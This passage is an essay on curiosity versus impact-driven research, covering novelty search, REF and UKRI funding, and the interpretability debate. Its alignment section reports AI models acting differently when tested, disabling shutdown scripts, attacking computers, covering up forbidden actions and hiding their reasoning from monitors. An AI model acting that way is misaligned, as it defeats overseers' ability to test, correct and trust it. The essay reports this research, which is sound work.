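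Other researchers describe the same weakness. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) warns that in a large space, novelty search can mostly explore regions that will never lead to a good solution. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) says it can also do badly when some of the differences it rewards are irrelevant to the task. Science has far more room for irrelevant novelty than a maze does. For example, a chemist could mix a new combination of household products every day for a lifetime without learning anything important.

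Stanley and Lehman know this, so they advise people to look for what is interesting as well as new. Stanley argues that experts develop a good sense of what is interesting over years of work, even if they can't justify it with numbers. But neither experiment tests that claim on scientists, since the maze experiment involved no experts and Picbreeder's visitors were judging pictures.

Stanley accepts another exception, for goals that are close. He says a company that wants to upgrade its software can set that as its goal. The blogger kingcnut, in *Review Essay* (2026), applies this to the moon landings, an obvious counterexample to the book. NASA faced serious unknowns, but engineers could break much of the task into problems they knew how to work on. Nobody could have done that in 1865, when Jules Verne wrote about firing people into space from a giant cannon. So a goal that is too distant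 to attempt directly in one century can become a sensible mission in the next.

Later algorithms combined the search for novelty with a goal. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley also helped to develop "quality diversity" algorithms, which look for many different solutions and try to make each one good. For a walking robot, such an algorithm might keep the best hopper, the best shuffler and the best strider. A clumsy early hopper then competes only with other hoppers, so it has time to improve. A funder could similarly choose the best proposals within each of several approaches instead of ranking them all on one list.

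The biggest difference is that scientists can think ahead. Jim Rutt, who interviewed Stanley, objected that a mouse could escape a maze with a simple rule, such as marking its path and turning back at any junction it has already visited. Stanley replied that the maze stands for problems with thousands or millions of dimensions, where we know nothing about the layout.

Unlike an algorithm that rewards networks for closeness to a goal, scientists can often choose a step for what it might lead to. A biologist who wants a drug will spend a year growing a protein crystal, which looks nothing like a healthy patient, because it will show the protein's shape and help a chemist design the drug. A practical goal can therefore guide research through many steps that don't resemble it, but only if someone can foresee them. Such reasoning wouldn't have led anyone from brain disease to the swimming algae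 behind optogenetics.

Research can also get stuck without aiming at usefulness. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science as a whole tends to improve its existing theories step by step and may miss better ones that would require starting again. Mabrok attributes this partly to the methods students learn and to grant agencies' preference for work that looks feasible, both of which affect curiosity-driven research too. The argument relies on an analogy and case studies, and it is hard to test because nobody can inspect the better theories that science is supposed to have missed.

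### When everyone picks the best approach

Woolley and Stanley mention that some people came to Picbreeder with a picture in mind. The variety came from many visitors with different tastes building on one another's work. In the same way, a field can explore widely even if every researcher has a definite goal, as long as they don't all take the same route.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all pick the same one, but the field might have a better chance of success if some worked on the other.

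Suppose 100 researchers want to solve a problem and have two independent approaches. With n people working on it, the better approach succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20)), and the other with probability 0.3 × (1 − e^(−n/20)). Each person added to an approach helps less than the one before. No number of people can raise the chances above 0.6 and 0.3, because the approach itself may be wrong.

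| People on the better approach | People on the other | Chance the better one works | Chance the other works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The last column is 1 minus the product of the two chances of failure. For the 60 to 40 split, this is 1 − 0.43 × 0.74, or about 0.68. Moving 40 people away from the better approach lowers its chance of success by only 3 percentage points, because it already had more people than it could use well.

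Researchers who want to have an impact should consider how much they would add to the overall chance of success by joining an approach. If 99 people are already on the better approach, one more raises that chance by about 0.02 percentage points. The same person would add about 0.59 points by starting on the other approach, nearly 30 times as much. Researchers who reasoned this way would keep moving until the split reached about 63 to 37, the best possible. So crowding onto the better approach comes from researchers misjudging how much they would add.

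The correct reasoning requires more information than the mistake does, because a researcher has to know roughly how many others are working on each approach and how quickly adding people stops helping. If 100 newcomers all read that an approach is neglected and move to it at once, they will crowd that one instead. A funder who can see the whole field, such as one deciding which alignment approaches to support, is better placed to avoid this.

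Curiosity can lead researchers to try different approaches without any of these calculations, but only if they are curious about different things. If they all find the same approach fascinating, they will crowd into it just as they would if they all thought it the most likely to work.

Ambition can also help by spreading researchers across different approaches. Kitcher points out that someone who wants personal credit may prefer an approach with fewer people to share it with. The custom of giving all the credit to the first discoverer makes researchers hurry, but Michael Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that it also encourages a useful division of labour. In the example, suppose that the first approach to succeed gets all the credit, its researchers share it equally, and each approach is equally likely to be first if both succeed. People who cared only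 about credit would then settle at about 80 to 20, with a 0.67 chance of success.

The benefits of splitting up depend on the example's assumptions that the approaches are independent and that a small group has some chance of success. If the second approach could succeed only when the first did, a 60 to 40 split would have a 0.57 chance of success, which is worse than putting everyone on the first. If neither approach had any chance with fewer than 80 people, dividing the field equally would guarantee failure.

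### Whether slower sharing keeps more ideas alive

Even if researchers start on different approaches, they may drop the better one after a run of bad luck. Kevin Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, suggests that this happened in the study of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any, and most researchers turned to stomach acid as the explanation. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria were a major cause.

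In Zollman's model, scientists choose repeatedly between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method they think is better, sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw all the results reached agreement faster, but groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better method.

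As a simplified example, suppose an old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one works for 60 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. In a trial on ten patients, the new treatment will cure four or fewer about one time in six, which makes it look worse than the old one. If everyone hears about such a trial at once and has no other evidence, they may all abandon the new treatment, and then nobody will collect the results that would correct the mistake. But if three groups each run their own trial before hearing from the others, all three will get a result that bad only about one time in 200, so at least one group will usually have a reason to continue.

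The result depends heavily on the model's settings. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) tested a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. In easier cases, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable. More data makes the treatment example easier too. With 100 patients in the trial instead of ten, the chance that the new treatment looks worse than the old one falls from about 17 per cent to under 2 per cent.

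A small field with noisy evidence may therefore benefit from researchers who don't follow every new result. But withholding results is a harmful way to preserve a variety of approaches, particularly when doctors are using the worse treatment in the meantime. Zollman found that scientists with strong initial beliefs can also preserve variety, because they keep testing an approach after others have given up. A funder could also pay a few groups to continue with an unpopular approach and let everyone read what they find.

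## What happens when researchers must prove their impact?

Funders who want research to be useful often ask researchers to prove that it is. In Britain, universities get more public money if they can document how their research changed something outside academia. In the United States, applicants to the NSF must say how a project might benefit society. Both requirements apply even to researchers with no practical aim. Many researchers say the pressure leads to exaggeration, and they are probably right, but there is much less evidence that the research itself has got worse.

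### How Britain scores impact

Expert panels grade British universities in a national exercise called the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Rounds finished in 2014 and 2021, and the next will finish in 2029. The results help to divide about £2 billion a year in block grants among universities. REF 2029 (2025) gives impact 25 per cent of the score, research outputs such as articles 55 per cent, and the research environment 20 per cent. NCCPE's *Research Excellence Framework (REF)* reports that impact's weight rose from 20 per cent in 2014 to 25 per cent in 2021. If the money followed the weights exactly, impact scores would determine how about £500 million a year is divided.

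Departments prove their impact with case studies of up to 2,200 words. Separate guidance from REF 2029 (2025) sets out what each one must show:

- The department's own staff did the research in 2008 or later.
- The research had an effect outside academia between August 2020 and July 2028. Effects on other researchers don't count, and neither do benefits that people expect later.
- The effect would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without the research.
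- Sources outside the university, up to ten of them, can confirm the main claims. They may be published reports or statements from people who benefited.

Panels judge how far the research's effect reached and how significant it was. If they decide the research did not make a real contribution to that effect, the case study gets the lowest grade.

A department with 50 full-time researchers has to submit four case studies, so each counts for about 6 per cent of its score. If it also submits 125 articles, each of those counts for less than half a per cent. One case study counts for as much as about 14 articles, which gives the department a strong reason to find a few impressive stories and polish them. But the four case studies don't have to represent the whole department, so it could get full marks for impact even if most of its researchers study things that nobody outside will ever use.

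### What the NSF asks for

The REF scores effects that have already happened, while the NSF asks applicants to predict them. Since 1997, NSF reviewers have judged proposals on both intellectual merit and "broader impacts", without giving either a fixed weight. Physics Today's *Should scientists and funders de-emphasize the “impact” criterion for research grants?* (2013) quotes the NSF's definition of broader impacts as the potential "to benefit society" and to help achieve "specific, desired societal outcomes".

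Researchers can propose benefits that don't come from their findings. A mathematician can offer to train students or run a workshop for schoolteachers without changing the research. This takes time, but it puts less pressure on mathematicians to change their research questions than a demand for useful theorems would.

Forecasts have a different weakness because nobody can check them when the funder decides. An applicant who promises too much may never have to answer for it, whereas a British department that claims an impact it never had risks an audit.

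### Promises that nobody believes

British and Australian funders have also asked applicants to forecast their impact. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 academics in the two countries about the statements they had to write. They call the result "impact sensationalism". The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* quotes a British professor on one such claim: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." According to Times Higher Education, an Australian professor told Chubb and Watermeyer it was virtually impossible to write a grant application without lying.

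Fifty interviews can show that some academics exaggerate and why, but not how many do, because the people who agree to talk about a policy may be the ones who dislike it most. Some interviewees may also have been describing what they think everyone else does. And exaggerating in an application doesn't necessarily affect the experiment that follows.

Exaggerating impact could still affect which experiments happen. If every applicant exaggerates equally, reviewers will rank the proposals as they would have anyway, and the exaggeration will only waste time. But if some applicants refuse, the funder will tend to choose those who exaggerate, and so select for a willingness to mislead. One interviewee said that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with their university. Britain's research councils dropped their separate impact statement in 2020, though the REF continued to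 score impact.

Case studies contain strong language too. Social Science Space (2023) published an analysis of 800 of them from the 2014 round, covering eight disciplines. They used 400 promotional terms at a combined rate of 2.11 per 100 words, compared with 1.55 in leading research articles. Writers in abstract fields such as physics used more of these terms than writers in fields such as education, perhaps because their research was harder to connect to practical results. These counts don't show whether the claims were false, since a department may describe an effect as large because it was.

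### The wish to help

For her doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, Chubb (2017) interviewed 51 academics in Britain and Australia. She reports that most felt a duty to share their work and wanted to make a difference, but many were uncomfortable about having to sell it. Some said they would redirect their work towards impact, often at the expense of its quality. They were describing what they expected to do, and nobody compared their research before and after. The interviewees also seem to be largely the same people as the 50 who discussed grant applications, so the two studies don't independently support each other.

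Crowding-out theory suggests that demanding proof of impact could also weaken researchers' wish to help. Fast Track Impact (2018) gives the example of researchers who were already trying to be useful before anyone scored their impact. If their university tells them that their case study is weak, or declines to submit it, they may stop trying. This is plausible, because a manager's grade is much more like an outside control than a patient's need is. But it is still a prediction, and if it came true, the fault would lie with the scoring system rather than with impact as a goal.

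Britain's largest academic union opposed the government's demands for impact as a threat to curiosity, and thousands of its members signed a petition. In *Curiosity and the Politics of Impact* (2014), the geographer Richard Phillips replied that curiosity may conflict with the "impact agenda" but need not conflict with impact itself. He accepted that British policy had favoured research with predictable results over more open-ended work. But he argued that practical problems often make people curious, as when a doctor notices something odd in a patient and a laboratory tries to explain it. Curiosity about other people's lives can also lead researchers to cooperate with them.

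Phillips described these two ways the motives can support each other but did not try to measure how often they do. Still, they are enough to answer the strongest version of the opposing view. In *Science versus Impact*, Rudnev argues that anyone who does science for impact isn't doing science, because every motive except curiosity is a conflict of interest. Rudnev says that finding a drug that works isn't science until someone asks why it works. By that standard, Pasteur's hope of saving silkworms would have been a source of bias, but it gave him no reason to want a wrong answer, unlike a researcher's need for a positive result for a case study.

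### Has the research got worse?

In *Beyond Academia*, Terämä, Smallman and colleagues (2016) found that departments with high impact scores in the 2014 round also tended to have high scores for their research. We would expect the reverse if departments had achieved impact by neglecting research quality. They also found no signs that panels preferred some kinds of impact, such as commercial products, to others, such as public engagement.

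This is good evidence that a department can do well on both, but weaker evidence that scoring impact did no harm. A rich department can hire excellent researchers and also pay someone to write excellent case studies, so it may score above average on both even if it has given up some quality for impact. The 2014 rules also accepted only case studies based on research of at least a moderate standard. They could draw on research from as far back as 1993, long before anyone knew that impact would count. The 2014 scores therefore show how useful research and good research went together before the policy had much time to change either.

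It is harder to find out whether researchers later changed their topics or methods. British universities all came under the new rules at the same time, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. A rise in applied research after 2014 could be due to the REF, to targeted funding, or to students and staff caring more about climate change. Interviews help to show what the pressure feels like. Grove (2017) asked academics in several disciplines whether they could still study what they thought mattered, and found that funders' demands pulled them in competing directions. But researchers may feel this pressure without changing their topics or methods.

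In 2013, two senior biomedical scientists in the United States made similar complaints about the NIH. Huda Zoghbi said that good basic scientists felt compelled to follow the fashion for turning discoveries into treatments. Marc Kirschner objected that applicants exaggerate the importance of the results they can predict, which are unlikely to be the most important ones. In his view, significant science "can only be viewed in the rearview mirror", as Physics Today reports. Neither offered data on how many scientists had changed the direction of their research.

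The organisers of the next REF have removed the minimum quality standard for research behind a case study, because they thought it was burdensome and excluded valuable local work. This change will help test whether impact and research quality go together. If they do, most case studies should still rest on good research. Otherwise, a department could get top marks for impact from a simple survey that changed how a city council runs its buses. Rewarding such a useful survey might be sensible, but it would give researchers less reason to be original.

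### Why proof of impact is different from impact

Researchers who must prove their impact have a reason to prefer effects that are quick, easy to trace to one group, and easy to document, even though none of these qualities makes an effect more valuable.

The most obvious problem is that research can take longer to have an effect than the REF allows. The REF's window is generous, since research from 2008 can count towards an effect in 2028, but it would still exclude a history like that of the leukaemia drug Gleevec, which drew on grants from the 1960s and reached the market in 2001. The share of American medical grants linked to a patent also keeps rising for decades after the award. A researcher who finishes a project in 2026 has two years to produce an effect in time for the next round, which might be enough to change a hospital's guidelines but not to develop a new class of drug.

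A benefit is also difficult to trace to one source when many people contributed. Suppose 20 laboratories each provide one step towards a treatment, and if any one of them had missed its step, another laboratory would soon have found it. The treatment may save thousands of lives, but no laboratory can honestly say that the benefit would have been much smaller without its work. A consultant who persuades one hospital to change a procedure can easily make that claim. The REF accepts indirect routes and lets several universities claim the same benefit, but each must show that its own contribution mattered.

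Some valuable effects leave little evidence. The REF counts harm that research prevented, but a department that helped to prevent an epidemic has to convince a panel that the epidemic would otherwise have happened. The REF also leaves benefits to other scientists out of the impact score. Optogenetics has mostly helped other scientists, so a discovery that led to a Nobel Prize could have earned its department very little for impact.

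Panels also depend on what departments tell them. Bournemouth University's *New study published comparing high-scoring and low-scoring impact case studies from REF2014* (2020) reports that high-scoring case studies described specific, large effects and linked them to the research more clearly than low-scoring ones did. They also often simplified the causes and expressed less uncertainty than academics usually do. Panels may have rewarded confident writing, or departments with a strong effect may have found it easier to write about. Either way, an honest account of a complicated history is at a disadvantage. Terämä and colleagues found that panels had no favourite kind of impact, but the concern remains because departments had already decided which stories to leave out.

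### Britain's argument over "curiosity-driven" money

In 2026 the dispute moved from how to score impact to how to divide the budget. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has £38.6 billion to spend over four years. It has reorganised most of this into three "buckets" for curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and help for innovative companies. A fourth part pays for what all three share, such as equipment and training. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives the figures for the first year.

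| What the money is for, 2026–27 | £ million | Share of whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven: grants for projects that researchers propose | 815 | 8.8% |
| Curiosity-driven: block grants to universities in England | 2,258 | 24.5% |
| Curiosity-driven: institutes, international subscriptions and other items | 580 | 6.3% |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 20.9% |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 17.8% |
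| Shared infrastructure, training and other support | 2,004 | 21.7% |

UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, defended the plan in February in *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community*. He said that curiosity-driven research was protected at "around 50%" of investment, the same as in recent years. He also argued that the public should expect a funder to make hard choices and do fewer things better.

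Hiranya Peiris, a Cambridge astrophysicist who has received UKRI money for curiosity-driven research, called the 50 per cent figure misleading in *Discovery is not the opposite of application* (2026) because it combines ordinary research grants with block grants, facilities and international subscriptions. Without the last three, the share that goes to researchers' own proposals after expert review is 8.8 per cent.

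Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The three curiosity-driven lines make up 51 per cent of the three buckets but only 40 per cent of the whole budget. Peiris's 8.8 per cent is a share of the whole budget, equivalent to 11 per cent of the three buckets. Most of the gap between the two sides comes from the block grants, since institutes and subscriptions are much smaller.

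Whether block grants support curiosity depends on how universities use them. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, asked UKRI why it counted all of this money as curiosity-driven. CaSE (2026) noted that the term usually means research done to understand something, and that not all of the money fits this description. Chapman (2026), in *Response to CaSE letter on UKRI Funding Structures*, answered that UKRI puts each budget line wholly in the bucket where it has the biggest strategic impact. That makes the accounts simpler, but readers then can't learn much from the label about why anyone is doing the research. The REF also helps to decide how much of the block grant each university gets, so a university's share of the largest item under "curiosity-driven research" depends partly on how well it can prove its impact.

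The new system could still reduce the pressure to exaggerate. Chapman says in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030* that UKRI will judge curiosity-driven proposals by their novelty and excellence, and may consider social impact for work on societal priorities. Heather Douglas similarly proposed a separate test of success for each type of research. An astronomer studying a distant galaxy would no longer need to invent a practical use for the research. According to the same article, money for researchers' own proposals rose from £737 million to £815 million in one year. UKRI plans to raise it to £866 million by 2029–30, or about 2 per cent a year, so inflation could cancel out most of the later growth.

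The danger is that officials will treat the buckets as separate kinds of research. Nicholas Stern, an economist who sits in the House of Lords, told Chapman in July that curiosity and the wish to be useful had overlapped constantly in his career. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Chapman agreed that money and people must be able to move between buckets. He also said that UKRI tracks about 50 key results and reports on them every quarter, which he described as "planning for decades but executing in quarters". If a manager's record depends on next quarter's results, projects with early results will look safer.

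### Why physicists lost money

Much of the anger came from physicists. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, the part of UKRI that runs large facilities and pays for astronomy and particle physics, had to cut its planned annual costs by £162 million by 2029–30. UKRI's *Open letter to research and innovation community July 2026* (2026) said that the council would keep its major facilities open and pay its international subscriptions in full, but give less priority to smaller facilities. *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reported that several significant international projects had been cancelled because of UKRI's cuts. In November, physicists and astronomers were still warning of a "spiral of decline" in universities, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s ‘move fast and break things’ attitude ‘damaging system’* (2026).

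These cuts are poor evidence about the effects of focusing on impact. Chapman attributes them to energy prices, exchange rates and an ambitious programme that the council could no longer afford, and says they are separate from the new buckets. The council's core budget is almost flat, at £835 million in 2026 and £842 million in 2029–30. The shortage of money forced the council to make cuts, but its priorities help to explain what it cut. UKRI says it chose by looking for the biggest impact on discovery, applications and growth. The Oxford Scientist's *Science for science's sake* quotes minutes from a council meeting that record "a major shift of funding from curiosity-driven research to priority areas".

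Peiris's main example shows what we could lose through such choices. British funders supported work on gravitational waves for more than forty years before anyone detected one, in 2015. A Glasgow group doing this work used what it had learned about suspending mirrors to build a small gravity sensor, which researchers have placed on volcanoes. Another technique from the work uses tiny vibrations to turn stem cells into bone-building cells. For most of those forty years, the group could not have documented either use. Like Gleevec, this example is a chosen success, so we can't infer from it how often such patience succeeds.

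### New Zealand's missions

New Zealand has gone further towards mission-directed research. In December 2024 its science minister, Judith Collins, removed the humanities and social sciences from the Marsden Fund, the country's main source of money for curiosity-driven research. She also asked that about half of the fund's grants go to proposals with economic benefits. The government argued that a small country trying to rebuild its economy should spend its limited research money on science that leads to growth and well-paid jobs.

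A report in 2026 then recommended organising science funding around four missions: farming and other biological industries, technology, the environment, and health and society. The government signalled that it would do so. In *Mission-led funding is mission impossible*, Austen Ganley, a biologist at the University of Auckland, accepts that all four are important and that research should benefit the country. He thinks missions work well for turning existing knowledge into a solution, as the atomic bomb project did, but says they are very bad at producing the knowledge in the first place. He wants half of the system to fund the best ideas on any subject.

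One of Ganley's examples is research on yeast, which revealed the "brakes" that stop cells from growing and helped scientists understand cancer. Whether a mission such as "healthy people" would have excluded that research depends on how officials interpret the mission. It is broad enough to include yeast if reviewers accept that basic biology matters to medicine, as NIH reviewers often have, but it would exclude yeast if each applicant had to show a likely benefit within a few years.

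Ganley's other example supports a different conclusion from the one he draws. For decades, researchers tried to build artificial intelligence by programming computers to manipulate symbols, but others eventually succeeded by letting computers learn from large amounts of data. Yet both groups wanted to build intelligent machines. The field lost time because too many researchers pursued the same approach. A funder can avoid this by supporting several approaches to one mission.

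## Should alignment researchers start from a theory of change or from curiosity?

Alignment researchers are having an argument similar to the one between Ganley and New Zealand's ministers. Some want each project to start from a theory of change, a stated series of steps by which the research should lead to a practical result. Others think choosing projects this way steers people away from the most important discoveries.

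The dispute is sharpest in interpretability, the study of how the processes inside an AI model produce its behaviour. Most current models are neural networks, which turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and pass them through many layers of calculation. Developers can see every number, but they don't know what most of them mean.

### Starting from a practical goal

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues announced a change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but progress had been disappointing, and newer models had begun to do worrying things that the team could study directly.

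They advise researchers to start by asking what would help the world handle the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Researchers then pick a stepping-stone goal, and finally a "proxy task", a test on today's models with a clear result. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

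Their main example comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's usual tests, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a "steering vector" for its awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model was running, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

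Lindsey's team only partly understood what was going on inside the model, but that was enough to repair a broken safety test. The Google DeepMind team points out that the 8 per cent figure may be flawed. If the vector also contained ideas related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though the team doubts that this happened.

They also advise trying the simplest method first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Confusion may not explain every model's behaviour, because another group found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally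 resisted shutdown even when told it took priority.

This scheme still lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. The period can be longer where experiments are slow. Hegemann, for example, could not have learned much about algae in two weeks. The team accepts that undirected work might produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to do it, but expects that the field already has too much of it because many researchers enjoy it most.

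### Trying to understand the whole machine

Four days later Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal view, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the practical approach to fixing a program by making it print messages as it runs, each of which gives a small and sometimes misleading clue. Gao likens the older goal to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer everything at once, including mistakes they hadn't thought to look for.

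Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from today's models. Researchers need to know why a safety method works, not just that it has worked so far, to tell which changes might break it. Gao thinks many practical methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao agrees with the Google DeepMind team that research needs feedback, and thinks the search for full understanding can provide it. One test is to find the "circuit", the small part of a network thought to produce a behaviour, and disable everything else. If the circuit explains the behaviour, the network should still show it.

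By this standard the field has made progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, but the circuit they found had more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models designed to be easier to understand, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Gao hopes the field can next work towards a fully understandable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model that is tiny by today's standards.

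One commenter replied that humans can't fully understand a large model because nobody could hold all its detail in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Networks also "self-repair". When researchers disable one part, other parts may take over its function, which hides what the disabled part did. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible and calls pursuing it a big bet with a big payoff.

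Both camps want curiosity and tests, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about what a researcher should be able to show after a few months. The Google DeepMind team would want success at a task related to safety, while Gao would accept a more rigorous explanation of a small model that nobody uses.

### Judging the research instead of the hope behind it

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to sorting research by its expected effects at all. Good research often connects distant subjects in ways nobody could have predicted. Physicists who studied the movements of the planets, for example, found laws that also apply to everything on Earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how AI might go wrong. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most existing safety research as useless or harmful.

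Ngo would instead favour research that looks for the worst thing a model might do, even if that is very rare, whereas most AI research tries to improve average performance. The research should also try to explain how the model thinks, not just describe how it behaves. Ngo compares AI research today to psychology in the 1950s, when many psychologists studied only behaviour and dismissed talk of mental states as unscientific. Psychologists later found that they couldn't explain language that way.

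One critic preferred to define alignment research as any work whose main purpose is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replied that readers can't tell from the papers of Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability, how much Olah wants to make AI safe and how much Olah simply finds neural networks fascinating. Ngo would rather a team hired someone who is fascinated by networks and rarely thinks about safety than someone who cares deeply about safety and finds networks dull. Another participant would make the opposite choice.

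Teams may not often have to choose. In Sauermann and Cohen's survey, scientists who cared more about contributing to society also tended to care more about intellectual challenge. Grant and Berry's experiments, although weak, suggest that people do their most creative work when they have both motives. Neither study addresses Ngo's further worry that if grants go to people who express the right concerns, applicants will learn to express them. British academics learned to promise impact in much the same way.

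In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Ngo objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have written a theory of change for their discoveries before making them, and that a requirement that work produce benefits within ten years would have made this even harder. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest, practical steps. Both could be right, since Ngo is talking about the greatest breakthroughs and Shah about progress as a whole, though Newton and Darwin are hand-picked successes.

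### Physics and nutrition

A related argument on AI safety forums uses physics as a model for alignment research. It draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that mature sciences advance quickly partly because their members work on problems they have the tools to solve, whether or not society needs the answers. Twentieth-century physicists asked theoretical questions and built up a body of knowledge, while nutrition researchers ask the directly useful question of what people should eat and have learned much less.

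This comparison has a selection problem, because nutrition might have progressed slowly whatever questions its researchers had asked. A physicist can often repeat an experiment under nearly identical conditions, but nobody can control what thousands of people eat for thirty years. One of nutrition's greatest successes also came from a practical problem. In the 1890s Christiaan Eijkman was looking for the cause of beriberi, a disease common in the Dutch East Indies, when he noticed that chickens fed on polished rice developed something similar. That observation helped lead to the discovery of vitamins.

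The forum argument also includes a good counterexample to itself. Virologists may be curious about problems they can study with the tools of molecular biology, but not very curious about what they would need to study to understand how viruses travel through the air. So a field that follows its curiosity may be choosing problems that suit its tools. Interpretability researchers also have powerful tools, and their experience with one of them suggests they face the same danger.

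### Where two methods came from

Learning from human feedback began with a clear practical purpose. Programmers often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do, and a machine that pursues a badly stated goal could be dangerous. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behavior and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for training the first. With less than an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Earlier researchers had also trained machines with human feedback, but this version worked with modern neural networks.

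OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into ChatGPT. Companies still use versions of it to shape how their chatbots behave, so it is probably the most widely used method to come out of alignment research. But it hasn't made models reliably safe. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

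Sparse autoencoders have a more roundabout history. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the brain's visual system respond to edges. They showed that a program learns to detect edges if it must describe natural images with only a few active elements at a time. Decades later, interpretability researchers suspected that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so mixes several into each neuron, which they called "superposition". To separate the concepts, they trained a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations using a few items from a long list of "features", hoping each feature would stand for one concept.

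This was use-inspired basic research. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes resolving superposition as the foundation for everything the team hoped to do later. Many others joined in, including the Google DeepMind team, who spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately the second network could reproduce the original activations, and the accuracy improved. But they now say they learned little in the first six months about whether the method would work as hoped, because nobody knew how useful a given level of accuracy was.

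The team learned more from proxy tasks. They had expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar text than ordinary detectors, and this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes people and places it can recall facts about from those it can't. But they were no better than the simple steering vector at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The team concluded that the method was useful but was getting too much of the field's effort.

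Opinion on the method is still mixed. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from a group at Oxford, warns that some of the features don't correspond to concepts people can understand or use. In the June edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call the method a valuable tool and propose a new version of it.

These histories don't clearly favour either approach. A theory of change led to feedback training, which worked as a method but left the larger problem unsolved. Curiosity about the brain produced an idea that interpretability researchers found useful 27 years later, but they then spent a long time improving a number from which they learned little.

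### What the past year has added

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. For years it mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it will continue some basic science.

One reason is that it is getting harder to learn what a model is thinking by reading what it writes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes practical tools for looking inside models more urgent. But it also supports Gao's warning about methods that work until they suddenly fail, because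 reading a model's reasoning was the simple method that had explained Gemini's behaviour a year earlier.

The team has also produced new tools. *Circuits Updates* for October, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), describes an improved "Jacobian lens", which translates activity in a model's middle layers into concepts people can read. The improved version detected the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. A company could use such a tool to monitor a model without understanding the rest of the network.

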